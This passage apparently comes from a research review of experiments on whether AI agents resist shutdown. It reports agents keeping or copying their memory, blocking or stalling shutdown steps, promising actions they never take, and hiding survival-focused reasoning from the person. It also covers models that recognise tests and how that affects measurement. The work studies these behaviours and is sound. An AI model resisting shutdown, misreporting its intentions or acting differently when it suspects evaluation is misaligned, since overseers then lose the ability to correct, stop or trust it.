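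The other two comparisons show why an observer shouldn't assume that an agent is protecting itself. In the third, the agent could have solved the problem by telling the person about the notes, but the threat to the clinic made it much more likely to keep or copy its memory. In the fourth, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. The difference of 13 percentage points could be due to chance, but none of these agents mentioned their own fate. An experiment that threatened only the agent's own service would have found a rate of 51 per cent, which would have looked like strong evidence of a wish to survive.

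A model's stated reasons are weak evidence either way. In 35 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the desired step and never did. The researchers could read the written reasoning of one model, gpt-oss-120b. In 35 of its 79 self-preservation cases, that reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but the model told the person so in only 17 of them.

### Changing the model's influence over the stop

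Few tests vary how much influence a model has over its own shutdown. In ShutdownMod, the agent can only respond to a request after it arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making a request would appear fully compliant. Zhang and colleagues vary the form of the agent's influence. In most of their scenarios the agent has to carry out the desired step itself, while in one set of versions the step happens unless the agent blocks it. In those versions, self-preservation rose from 30 to 35 per cent, but blocked outcomes fell from 24 to 16 per cent. The agents protested more, though they usually let the step go ahead. Stalling was no longer enough to prevent it, so the comparison changes how much an agent has to do as well as how far it can lower the chance of a stop.

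Cullen and colleagues' prompts for language models trained to be neutral about run length come closer to a direct test, because they include the chances of shutdown and the score for each length. The off-switch gridworld also has explicit rewards and a button with a known effect. Researchers could extend either design by separately varying the number of jobs left, the value of each job and the button's effect, then measuring how much reward a model gives up. If the amount grows with both the remaining value and the button's effect, the best explanation is the value the model would lose by being shut down. If the model presses a button that does nothing, or gives up as much for one remaining job as for ten, another explanation is more likely.

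Such an experiment would still have to deal with models that recognise tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two of the three models with readable reasoning called almost every run a test, and they showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent of those runs. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent. Recorded work may help make tests more realistic. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. SWE-chat transcripts with a shutdown request scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, while the two sets of benchmark tasks scored 0.95 and 0.98.
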